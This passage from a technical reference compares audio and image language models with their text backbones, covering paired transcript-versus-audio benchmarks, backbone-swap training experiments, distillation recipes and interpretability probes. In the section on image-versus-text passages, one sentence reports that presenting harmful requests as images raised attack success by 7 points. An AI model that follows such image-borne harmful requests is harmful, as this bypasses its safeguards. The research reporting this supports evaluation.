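Suppose a system scores 0.48 on recordings of the calls and 0.30 on the transcripts, a difference of 0.18. The cascade scores 0.34 with the recordings and 0.33 with the exact transcripts, a difference of 0.01. The system's gain is 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17. If the same system had scored 0.46 on the transcripts, its gain would be only 0.01. It would still beat the cascade by 0.14 on the recordings, but that lead would come from better decisions about the words.

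A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero after a correction for testing 23 systems at once. The cascade's measured change was +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.05. Two other language models reading the same Whisper transcripts changed by +0.02 and +0.03. Subtracting the cascade's change therefore makes little difference here, so a system's gain is close to its own change from transcript to audio.

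The text twin requires no access to the backbone, so the test works on closed systems that accept text as well as audio. The tester also doesn't need to identify the backbone, which is easy to get wrong. For example, *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2-Audio's backbone as Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's developers name Qwen-7B.

### Which systems pass

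In September 2026 Mangla ran 28 systems from 11 vendors. Five of them had no way to take a transcript, and 11 of the other 23 passed. These are some of the results:

| System | Score on calls with a cue | Gain (95% interval) | Passes | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.57 | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | Yes | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 0.56 | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.32) | Yes | 28% |
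| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.40 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | Yes | 12% |
| Voxtral Small | 0.23 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | Yes | 2% |
| gpt-realtime-2.1 | 0.38 | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | No | 9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.14 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) | No | 2% |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | Outside the formal test | 2% |
| Cascade | 0.34 | Reference | | 5% |

The last column covers the 130 scenarios whose correct action depends on the sound, and counts a scenario only if the system gets every version right. All the text twins score zero because they receive the same transcript for every version. Eight systems do significantly better than the cascade, and all eight also pass the null test.

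Ultravox has no detectable gain from sound, as its training to imitate a text backbone would suggest, though the interval includes small gains.

Voxtral Small probably passes for the wrong reason. It chooses an action on 65% of the recorded calls but only 37% of the transcripts, so its gain from audio comes largely from how often it takes no action when given the transcript. This violates the test's main assumption, that switching from transcript to audio would change the score of a system that ignores the cues by as much as it changes the cascade's. Voxtral Small also gets every version right in only 2% of scenarios.

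The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Cuervo and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio, which is not in VoxParity, loses a lot of accuracy when it receives the same words as speech rather than text. Such a system would need an equally large benefit from the cues just to reach a gain of about zero. Calls without a cue can be used to check for this loss, because the sound in them offers no benefit to offset it. Only Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni had a significantly negative result on those calls, and it did not pass.

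A system that fails the test may still use the audio. Of the 12 that failed, 8 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, but only 3 did with a margin of 0.05. The original test also measures correct actions rather than changes in behaviour. If an agent hears the monitor but chooses the wrong protective step, it may get no more credit than an agent that never heard it. Counting how often a system's action differs from its text twin's would catch such cases.

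In most errors, the system acts on the words rather than the sound. The 28 systems carried out the routine request on 41% of calls where the sound called for a protective action, and took a protective action on 12% of calls where it didn't. The cascade's figures are 58% and 15%. This imbalance is partly built into the test, since the words always point to the routine action. Comparing each system with its own text twin is more informative. For the 23 systems with a twin, hearing the call reduced wrongly executed requests by 12 percentage points, from 54%, and left unnecessary protective actions unchanged. The sound therefore helps on average, but it doesn't change the outcome in most of the calls where the words mislead the text twin.

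### Hearing a cue and acting on it

An agent that takes the same action as its text twin may still have heard the cue, so Mangla also asks each system a multiple-choice question about what is audible on the call. All four leading systems recognised the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. On the clips that human volunteers were also tested on, these four systems recognised 77% of the cues after a correction for guessing, close to the volunteers' 79%.

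Mangla estimates that the four systems' average score would rise by 0.04 if they heard perfectly, and by 0.28 if they always made the right decision about what they already hear. Some of the 0.28 gain may come from debatable answers in the key, since the volunteers chose the expected action for only 70% of the cues they reported hearing, compared with 62% for the leading systems. However, the volunteers did not see the company policy that many scenarios include.

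On calls that depend on the caller's emotional state, the four systems had a gain of 0.33 when the instructions explained how to respond to that state and 0.00 when they didn't. The systems also reacted more to alarm than to quieter states. They followed the words on 6% of the calls where they had recognised panic, gasping or grief, and on 52% where they had recognised states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. Mangla chose these comparisons after looking at the data, so they need confirmation on new scenarios.

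Models do better when the sound is described in text. When Mangla added a written description of the caller's voice and a stated rule, gemini-3.7-flash went from 40% to 83% correct on emotional calls that originally had no rule. The cascade's language model, which receives no audio, scored 0.76 on all calls with a cue when it was given the exact transcript and a description. No system that worked from audio without such help scored above 0.57. The descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the voices, so a real captioner would do worse. Still, the result suggests that a text model can use these cues well when it receives them as text, and that some systems fail to act on a sound because their audio processing is weakly linked to how they choose a response.

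The evidence is limited because one synthetic voice speaks in 298 of the 309 scored calls, and exaggerated synthetic emotion may be easier to recognise, or to dismiss, than real emotion. However, Mangla also recorded 49 versions in person, and gemini-3.7-flash's gain on those was about the same as on synthetic speech. No person rated 247 of the scored calls. They were included based on a Gemini model's ratings, which agreed with people's on only 33% of the 61 clips that both had checked. The human comparison is even weaker, because it comes from about 20 unpaid volunteers, one of whom gave 23% of the answers, and the game told them that the caller's voice determines the right move.

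### Emotion in the words and in the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests emotion separately from action. Its benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker feels, across four conditions: neutral words in an emotional voice, matching words and voice, conflicting words and voice (as in sarcasm), and wordless sounds such as laughter and sighs.

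The neutral sentences are the clearest test of whether a model uses the voice. Actors say lines like "It's eleven o'clock" in happy, angry or frightened tones, so the words give little or no clue to the emotion. Each chance level below is the accuracy a model would get if it gave each answer as often as it does now but ignored the input.

| Model | Audio only | Chance level | Audio and transcript | Chance level |
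|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 12.8% | 41.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 10.9% | 19.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 10.7% | 24.6% | 11.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 12.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models largely transcribe and make little use of the voice, but their results show that the models do use it to some extent. With audio alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 22 points above its chance level, which a system that had only the words couldn't achieve. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scores only 5 points above chance.

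The strongest sign of a preference for text is Qwen2.5-Omni's drop in accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% when the transcript is included. The transcript adds no words that the recording lacks, so neutral words seem to influence the model more as text than as audio. The wording of the question also changes between these two runs, which may explain some of the drop.

The other conditions tell us less about how much the models rely on text. On laughter, sighs and similar sounds, the models score between 15.7% and 22.7%, below the 32.6% from always choosing the most common emotion. When the words and voice conflict, the best score is 42.6%, only slightly above the 39.0% from always choosing the most common label. These scores show that the 2025 models were poor at naming emotions, but the cause could be poor audio processing, reliance on the words or difficulty with the categories themselves.

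### When the audio and the text disagree

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) uses transcripts that contradict the recordings, whereas LISTEN's transcripts match them. Each item pairs natural speech with a transcript that gets one detail wrong, such as "five cats" when the speaker said "three cats". The model is warned that the transcript may be incorrect and must choose between the two versions based on what it hears. The test has 57,602 items in eight languages.

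The four models are all older ones, so the rates below don't describe current systems:

| Model | Correct with audio alone | Followed the text in a conflict | Most that poor hearing could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2% | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 44.2% |

A model can follow the text in a conflict without ignoring the audio. A model that ignored the audio would follow the text in almost every conflict and, given only the audio, would answer about half the questions correctly, since there are two options. None of the four models behaves this way. Even Qwen2-Audio, which follows the wrong transcript in most conflicts, answers 77.9% of the questions correctly from the recording alone.

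The last column estimates how much of the text-following could come from not understanding the audio. A model that guesses between two options is wrong half the time, so Qwen2-Audio's 22.1% error rate with audio alone could mean it guessed on up to 44.2% of items. Even if it relied on the transcript for all of those, it would still have followed the text in another 19% of conflicts, where it could answer from the recording. For the other three models, this remainder is 9 to 13%.

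Billa also replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript of it and kept the same warning, so Gemini and GPT-4o had to choose between two texts. Gemini followed the wrong text 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. Both models can therefore act on the warning, but they do so less reliably when the trusted source is audio.

Changing the prompt can change how often a model follows a wrong transcript, even when the audio stays the same. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the wrong transcript 19.0% of the time. This fell to 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted, and rose to 33.0% when the prompt instructed Gemini to transcribe the audio before answering. A rate from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on the audio.

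To find where the preference for text comes from, Billa fine-tuned parts of Ultravox on conflicting examples. Training only the connector increased text-following from 49.4% to 75.9% on new kinds of conflict, while training the language model with LoRA reduced it to 25.5%. Billa concludes that the preference depends more on the language model than on the audio input. But both versions got only 54% to 56% right with audio alone, which is close to guessing, so the version with the retrained connector may rely on text because it no longer processes speech well.

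The LoRA version's result is odder, because it picks the spoken answer in about 75% of conflicts even though it does very poorly without a transcript. It may have learned to choose whichever option contradicts the transcript. Billa's published prompts include the warning about errors only with conflicting transcripts. If the training used the same prompts, the model could have learned from the warning when to choose that option.

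Conflict tests on tone of voice need the same control. Banerjee and colleagues paired recordings with written claims that contradicted the voice, such as a claim that the speaker was male when the voice was female. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of conflicts. But with audio alone, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 identified the emotion in only 9.9% of clips, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Because it showed no usable knowledge of the emotion, how often it followed the text on emotion is little evidence of which source it prefers. Banerjee and colleagues exclude it from their closer analysis of emotion for this reason.

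### The same text as characters or as a picture

An ideal reader would answer a question the same way whether it came as typed text or as a clear picture of that text. Because both versions have the same content, comparing a model's answers to them shows how far its ability with text carries over to images.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, December 2025) tested 15 models on four sets of questions, giving each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. It also had the models transcribe the images, and counted only questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly. The first column below shows how often a model gave the same answer to these questions in all three formats, averaged over the four sets. The other columns show accuracy on MMLU, one of the four sets.

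| Model | Same answer in all formats | MMLU as text | MMLU as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

Most of the models do best with text. Misread letters can't explain the difference, because the models had read the words correctly. As with speech tasks that can be solved from the text alone, a disagreement between a model's answers to the text and picture versions points to an error rather than to extra information in the picture.

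Like raw agreement, the consistency score rises with accuracy. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini solves between 93.7% and 95.1% in each format, so it must give the same correct answer in all three formats on at least 83% of them. A model that can't solve a problem often gives a different wrong number each time. On a set of simple equations, Phi-4 gets 13% to 17% right in each format and gives matching answers only 1.3% of the time.

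Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model solves the same problems in each format. On the mathematics problems, Phi-4 solves 76.5% as text, 55.8% in the mixed format and 54.5% as images. If success in one format were independent of success in the others, it would solve about 23% in all three and 95% in at least one. It actually solves 36.7% in all three and 85.9% in at least one. The problems it solves in each format therefore overlap a good deal, but it still solves many problems in one format and not in another.

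These scores don't show how often each model gives the same answer when a question is repeated in the same format. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 give different answers across formats on less than 10% of questions, and some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

In a harder version of the test with ten images per question, most models did better with coloured text than with black text, while the font made little difference. Low resolution reduced the consistency of several models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, mainly because they misread more of the text.

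### A picture of a passage against what the model remembers

A change of format can also affect whether a model believes what it reads. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, first found questions that a model answered the same way five times from memory. They then gave it a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text, and measured how often it adopted the passage's answer in all three attempts. Their score compares the two rates:

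$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{image}} - F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}} + F_{\text{text}}}$$

$F$ is the share of questions on which the model adopts the passage's answer. A positive $G$ means the model does so more often when the passage is an image than when it is text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores +42.9 on one of the two datasets, so it adopts the passage's answer 2.5 times as often from an image as from text. $G$ doesn't show how high the two rates are, since 50% against 20% gives the same $G$ as 5% against 2%.

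Across 13 models and two datasets, 18 of the 26 scores are positive, but 10 of those 18 are below 5. GPT-4o is positive on one dataset (+9.8) and negative on the other (−14.7), and two versions of LLaVA are negative on both. The models' general preference for images is therefore weak. Still, the results don't fit the idea that these models always trust text more than images.

When Lee and colleagues gave a model a text and an image that supported two different wrong answers, the order often decided which one the model followed. Reversing the order changed the sign of $G$ for 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. Lee and colleagues describe the preference as essentially arbitrary, but in 12 of these 14 reversals the model favoured whichever source came second. OmniVinci, for example, scores −64.7 when the image comes first and +86.6 when the text does. A conflict test that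 uses only one order could easily make a preference for the latest source look like a preference for text or images.

Format also affects safety. Presenting harmful requests as images instead of text raised the success rate of attacks by 7 percentage points on average.

### Checks on legibility and clear speech

Some newer models show no such gap on simple reading tasks. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 up to 48 invented facts on a page and asked for one of them. Both models scored 100% with text and with a clear image, though scores this high could hide a smaller difference. Their accuracy was between 15% and 25% with a small, blurred image, so the test can detect reading problems. On a harder task, which required adding six of the numbers, Claude scored 82.5% with text and 100% with the image.

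Speech can produce a false gap if the recording is unclear. Li and Shi gave Qwen2.5-Omni 24 invented facts as text and as speech from three synthetic voices:

| Input | Clips the model could transcribe | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | | 96% |
| Robotic voice | 71% | 83% |
| First clear voice | 88% | 100% |
| Second clear voice | 96% | 100% |

The gap between speech and text appeared with the robotic voice but disappeared with the clearer voices. A tester who used only the robotic voice might have concluded that the model reasons less well from speech than from text. The difference in accuracy was only three questions, but a second measurement gave a similar result. The answer became readable inside the network about 1.2 layers later for the robotic voice than for text, and about 0.4 layers later for the clearer voices.

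Any comparison that uses synthetic speech needs a check that the words can be recovered from the audio. Mangla included a call in VoxParity only if a separate recogniser could recover its words. Li and Shi's check is stricter because they have the tested model transcribe each clip, and a model may fail to understand speech that a good recogniser transcribes easily.

On long tasks, a model's output can differ between a recording and its transcript even when the speech is clear. Li and Shi had Gemini 3.1 Pro review 21 long recordings and papers, either directly or from its own transcript. The direct reviews covered 65% of the facts on a checklist, and the transcript-based reviews covered 77%. Of the 362 facts missing from the direct reviews, 361 were in the model's transcripts. The checklists came from the same model's transcripts, which may make it look better than it is, but it had clearly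 picked up most of what it left out. A difference between answers to a recording and to its transcript can therefore arise while the model is writing, even if it recognised every word.

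## Training the same multimodal recipe on different backbones

The experiments so far change the input to finished models. A researcher with enough computing power can instead change the backbone, by training several language models into multimodal models with the same recipe and comparing the results.

### What changing only the backbone isolates

It is hard to isolate the backbone's effect by comparing finished models, because they differ in many other ways. If an audio model built on Qwen beats one built on Llama, the cause could be the backbone, the encoder, the training data or the training method. Choices other than the backbone matter a lot. In scores collected by Lu and colleagues, three audio models built on the same backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, range from 66.6% to 73.3% on MMAU and from 47.3% to 58.6% on MMAR.

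If everything except the backbone stays fixed, a difference in score must come from the backbone or from random variation between training runs. Swapping backbones can give causal evidence that the choice of backbone matters, but it does not show which property is responsible, because two language models differ in size, vocabulary and training text.

### Eight audio models from one recipe

Lu and colleagues turned eight language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters into audio models. They gave each one the same Whisper encoder and the same kind of connector, and trained each audio model on the same 877 hours of audio. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen, so training could not change a backbone's weights to make up for missing knowledge.

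They also tested the backbones on text in two ways. AKB-2000 is a set of 2,000 four-option questions about sound, on topics such as music theory and which words rhyme. In the other test, the backbones answered the MMAU and MMAR questions from descriptions of the recordings written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Backbone | AKB-2000 | MMAU from descriptions | MMAU from audio | MMAR from audio |
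|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.4 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 47.7 |

On MMAU, the best and worst audio models are 10.2 points apart. Each score has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the backbone clearly matters, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. More data can matter as much as a better backbone. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an earlier model with the same Llama backbone and ten times the training data, scores 66.0%.

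The correlations between text and audio scores range from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers can use cheap text tests to choose a backbone before paying for multimodal training.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models. Even the highest, 0.82, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.97. Much of the MMAU correlation comes from the gap between a strong group of five backbones and a weak group of three. Within the strong group, the correlation between scores from descriptions and scores from audio is only 0.14 on MMAU, though it is 0.70 on MMAR. The text tests seem useful for ruling out a weak backbone, but they may not identify the best of several strong ones.

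The correlations also don't show that knowledge about sound in particular carries over. Models that do well on one AKB-2000 category tend to do well on all of them, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of general language ability. A generally better language model would probably do better on audio questions too, even without special knowledge of sound.

The link is strongest for speech, where scores from descriptions and from audio have a correlation of 0.81. It is weaker for music and other sounds, especially on MMAR. Lu and colleagues suggest that the connector had too little training data in those areas, so the audio side limited every model. Speech had 404 hours of audio, so this explanation fits music, which had 144 hours, better than other sounds, which had 329. Another possible reason is that many speech questions depend on the words spoken, and the backbone can answer them once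 the connector conveys those words.

### Image models

Similar correlations exist for images. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) found that language models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, showed more visual aptitude. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the leaderboard scores of 17 finished image models with those of their language models. The rank correlation was 0.791, and a text score 10 points higher corresponded to an image score about 2.3 points higher.

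Those 17 models differ in much more than their backbones. A developer with a large budget may have both a better language model and better image data, which would produce a correlation even if the backbone had little effect.

Li and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment, training more than 150 image models from 34 backbones in seven families. All used the same vision encoder and drew on the same image data. Training began with the connector alone and then changed the weights of the whole model, including the backbone. They describe the average score on 35 image benchmarks with the formula

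$$P = A\,S + (B_0 - B_m S)\ln D + P_0$$

$S$ is a weighted combination of the backbone's scores on 40 text benchmarks, $D$ is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A positive $B_m$ means stronger backbones gain less from more data.

The formula misses the actual scores by 1.3 percentage points on average. It also works for backbones much larger than those used to fit it, with errors of 1.9 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.7 for the instruction-tuned version. With its constants for base models, the formula predicts that switching from the weakest to the strongest backbone of up to 8 billion parameters adds roughly 13 points, while increasing the data from 12.5 to 50 billion tokens adds about 2. This is stronger evidence that the choice of backbone affects image performance than the leaderboard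 correlation is.

A comparison may still be unfair when every backbone is trained with the same recipe. Li and colleagues found that the best batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update) increases with the strength of the backbone and the amount of data. Their main experiment used a batch size of 512 throughout, which probably suited some backbones better than others.

Li and colleagues also report that some text benchmarks have a negative relationship with image performance, and suggest that developers have tuned models to those tests. The evidence for this is weak. The formula gives 11 of the 40 benchmarks a negative weight, but a benchmark that overlaps with others can get a negative weight even if models that do well on it also do well on images. For example, a test of formal fallacies has a negative weight, yet it is among the text benchmarks most strongly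 correlated with DynaMath, a test of visual mathematics.

### Matching rankings and matching answers

A correlation across models says nothing directly about whether each multimodal model gives the same answers as its backbone. In this invented example, three backbones answer 100 questions from captions, and the multimodal models built on them answer the same questions from pictures:

| Pair | Backbone right | Multimodal model right | Both right | Exactly one right | Error consistency |
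|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 42 | 46 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 56 | 38 | 0 |

The backbones rank in the same order as the multimodal models built on them, and the correlation between their scores is exactly 1. But each backbone and its multimodal model give different answers to at least 38 to 50 of the 100 questions, depending on the pair, and they fail on the same questions no more often than two unrelated systems with the same accuracies would.

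If several backbones have nearly equal scores, small random differences can destroy the correlation between backbone and multimodal scores, even when every multimodal model agrees closely with its own backbone. Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues report scores rather than item-by-item agreement, so their results show that better backbones tend to produce better multimodal models, but they don't show how many answers those models inherit.

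### Backbones that write their own training answers

In the audio experiment, the backbone also influenced its own training data. Lu and colleagues used self-distillation, a method that *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. It starts with a recording and a text description that includes more than the words spoken. One description quotes the sentence "If not me, then who?" and notes that the speaker is a woman who sounds sad and speaks slowly and very quietly.

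The backbone reads the description $d$ with a prompt $p$, such as a request to describe the clip briefly, and writes an answer:

$$y = B(d, p)$$

The multimodal model then receives the recording $a$ in place of the description, and training adjusts the connector to make $y$ more likely. If this worked perfectly, $M(a,p)$ would equal $B(d,p)$. This is the definition of inherited behaviour from the beginning of this reference, with a rich description as the text version of the recording. The training therefore aims for agreement with the backbone.

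Different backbones produce different training answers. For the sad speaker, Llama 3.1 wrote about "a melancholic, introspective tone", while Qwen2.5 quoted her words and listed properties of her voice. Swapping the backbone in this recipe therefore changes both the model that interprets the sound and the answers it learns to reproduce. The 10-point spread on MMAU combines the two effects.

Lu, Chen and colleagues tested the second effect by changing only which language model wrote the training answers. Audio models trained on their own backbone's answers did better than those trained on another model's, even when the other model was larger. One explanation is that a model trained on another model's answers has to learn an unfamiliar style as well as how to interpret sound.

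Self-distillation can't be the only reason that text scores predict multimodal scores. In the image experiment, every backbone learned from the same dataset rather than from its own answers, and text scores still predicted the results well.

A model that imitates its backbone can still be sensitive to tone if the descriptions given to the backbone mention it. On tasks that depend on how someone speaks, DeSTA2.5-Audio scores 63.7%, while a cascade that gives its backbone only a transcript scores 40.5%. On VoiceBench, where most answers depend on the words, the cascade scores slightly higher, at 77.5 against 74.5. A model like this could agree closely with a backbone that reads descriptions but much less with one that reads transcripts.

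### Learning from responses to transcripts

*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiVA, which uses transcripts instead of descriptions. At the input, training brings a recording's audio vectors closer to the embeddings of the words in its transcript. At the output, it brings the language model's internal state just before the reply closer to the state that the transcript produces. The same final layer turns both states into probabilities, so identical states would give identical probabilities for the first token of the reply.

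Both parts are necessary. Without the input comparison, accuracy on spoken questions falls only from 55.2% to 52.6%, but the model usually replies to the speech and ignores a written instruction to translate it. It answers in the requested language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full version.

This training can also pass on the backbone's flaws. Llama 3 tends to write Chinese and Japanese translations in Latin letters, and DiVA does the same, although its training used only English recordings. Held and colleagues report that this tendency also hurts Ultravox. Such a flaw is useful evidence of inheritance because it is unlikely to come from the recording, whereas a correct answer could.

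DiVA's output comparison covers only the start of the reply, so later parts can drift from what the backbone would have written. This may help explain DiVA's large gap between text and speech in Cuervo and colleagues' results.

Ultravox also learns to imitate its backbone, and more directly than DiVA. For version 0.4, Fixie AI added continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B to speech recognition data. The code for version 0.5, *ultravox-v0_5-llama-3_1-8b / ultravox_model.py*, shows how a comparison with the backbone works. The backbone first computes its next-token probabilities from text alone. The program then measures the KL divergence between these and the probabilities that the model computes from audio:

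$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(\cdot \mid t, y_{<i})\,\|\,M(\cdot \mid a, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $t$ is the text version of the recording and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. This comparison covers the whole reply, unlike DiVA's output comparison.

Ultravox's high kappa with its matched cascade is therefore partly a result of its training goal. But the comparison used multiple-choice tests, which differ from the continuations in the version 0.4 training data, so the high agreement suggests that the imitation extends beyond the kind of text used in training.

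### Speech models that lean differently from their backbones

Not every tendency carries over from the backbone to the multimodal model. Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, tested six LLaMA-Omni speech models and their backbones on 449 questions, each with a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female answer. In one question, a new neighbour has moved in, and the choice is between planning a barbecue and talking about home decor and recipes. The speech models received the questions in four male and four female synthetic voices, while the backbones received them as text.

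The lean in this table is the share of male answers minus the share of female ones, so a positive number means a preference for male answers:

| Speech model | Backbone's lean | Speech model's lean | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.02 | 0.38 | 56% | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 0.5B | −0.29 | 0.62 | 52% | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.24 | 80% | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 3B | −0.22 | 0.04 | 76% | 0.52 |
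| LLaMA-Omni2 7B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 80% | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 14B | −0.15 | 0.17 | 75% | 0.54 |

Three backbones lean female, two lean male and one is nearly neutral, but all six speech models lean male. Choi and colleagues describe all six male leans as significant, although the 3B model's is not (p = 0.433). The backbone's lean also poorly predicts the speech model's, with a correlation of about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with six models.

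Overall agreement can hide such a change. The 14B model gives the same answer as its backbone on 75% of the questions, but its lean has the opposite sign because most of the answers that changed did so in one direction. A developer who had checked this backbone for gender bias in text would have learned little about the speech model's bias.

The speaker's voice doesn't seem to cause the leans. Each model gave largely the same answers to male and female voices, and making the voices gender-neutral barely changed the leans. Choi and colleagues attribute them to the Whisper encoder, which all six models share. But the models also share a design and may have learned from similar speech data, and the experiment did not include a different encoder.

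The question format could also explain the result. On 402 questions unrelated to gender, such as whether to recommend a trip to nature or to a city, LLaMA-Omni 8B matched its backbone only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. A tendency to choose one letter, A or B, could cause this. If the male answer appeared more often under that letter, the same tendency would look like a gender bias.

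Adding a third option, "Cannot be determined", also changed the results considerably. LLaMA-Omni 8B's share of male answers, excluding neutral ones, fell from 69% to 34%, and only two of the six models still had a significant male lean. The original leans therefore may not reflect a stable gender bias.

Shuffling the answer options would test the letter explanation. Giving the speech models the questions as text would help separate the other explanations. If their answers still leaned male, the cause would probably be a change in the language model during speech training. If their answers leaned the same way as their backbones' answers, the cause would more likely be the speech input. Testing the claim about Whisper directly would require swapping the encoder and keeping everything else fixed.

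## Evidence from inside the models

A multimodal model and its text backbone can reach the same answer by different processes. Suppose a recording describes a football match and the question asks for the topic. A speech model might turn the sound into something like words and then process them as its backbone would process a transcript. Or it might have learned in training to associate certain stretches of sound with "sports", without ever representing the whole sentence. It answers "sports" in both cases, so we can't tell from the matching answer which process it used. Two systems that process words identically can also disagree because one of them misrecognises an important word.

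Researchers therefore also examine what a model computes between the input and the answer. Each token or audio vector has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector called a hidden state. Each layer in turn updates these hidden states (Ultravox has 32 layers). Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and neurons transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

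### Components shared by speech and text

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for the components that Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox use when the same fact is given as speech and as text. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether certain stations on a map are open or closed, and asked a two-option question about that detail. They scored every head and neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the right option. Then they kept only the highest-scoring components and gave the others the values they take when the sentence states the opposite. The resulting subsets, called circuits, preserved at least 80% of the original performance with the top 20% of components in Qwen2-Audio and the top 10% in Ultravox.

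The overlap between the speech circuit and the text circuit varies by position. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical circuits, Qwen2-Audio scores about 0.01 at the positions that hold the sentence, while Ultravox scores above 0.40. The two models score 0.54 to 0.68 at the positions of the question and 0.66 to 0.89 where they produce the answer.

Cho and colleagues also swapped the circuits, for example by using the speech circuit while the model read text. Performance hardly changed when they did this at the question or answer positions, but it fell almost to guessing when they did it at the sentence positions. Even the components that Ultravox shares at the sentence positions therefore don't seem to perform the same function for both inputs.

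Speech and text therefore appear to take different paths through the model at first and join before it answers. This compares the multimodal model with its text twin, which for Ultravox is also the backbone. For Qwen2-Audio, the result doesn't show whether the shared later part resembles the original language model.

### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property. Billa trained probes on 1,000 recordings to predict loudness, pitch and the characters of the transcript at nine layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. He also used the logit lens, which needs no training. It applies the model's final conversion step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

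| Measure | Ultravox, first layer | Ultravox, last layer | Qwen2-Audio, first layer | Qwen2-Audio, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in loudness explained by the probe | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Variation in pitch explained by the probe | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Characters recovered by the probe | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Logit-lens tokens found in the transcript | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

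Both models keep information about loudness and pitch to the end, though the pitch information weakens. Billa interprets the character probe as a sign that Qwen2-Audio's encoder outputs something close to text from the start, while Ultravox's language model has to build up the text layer by layer.

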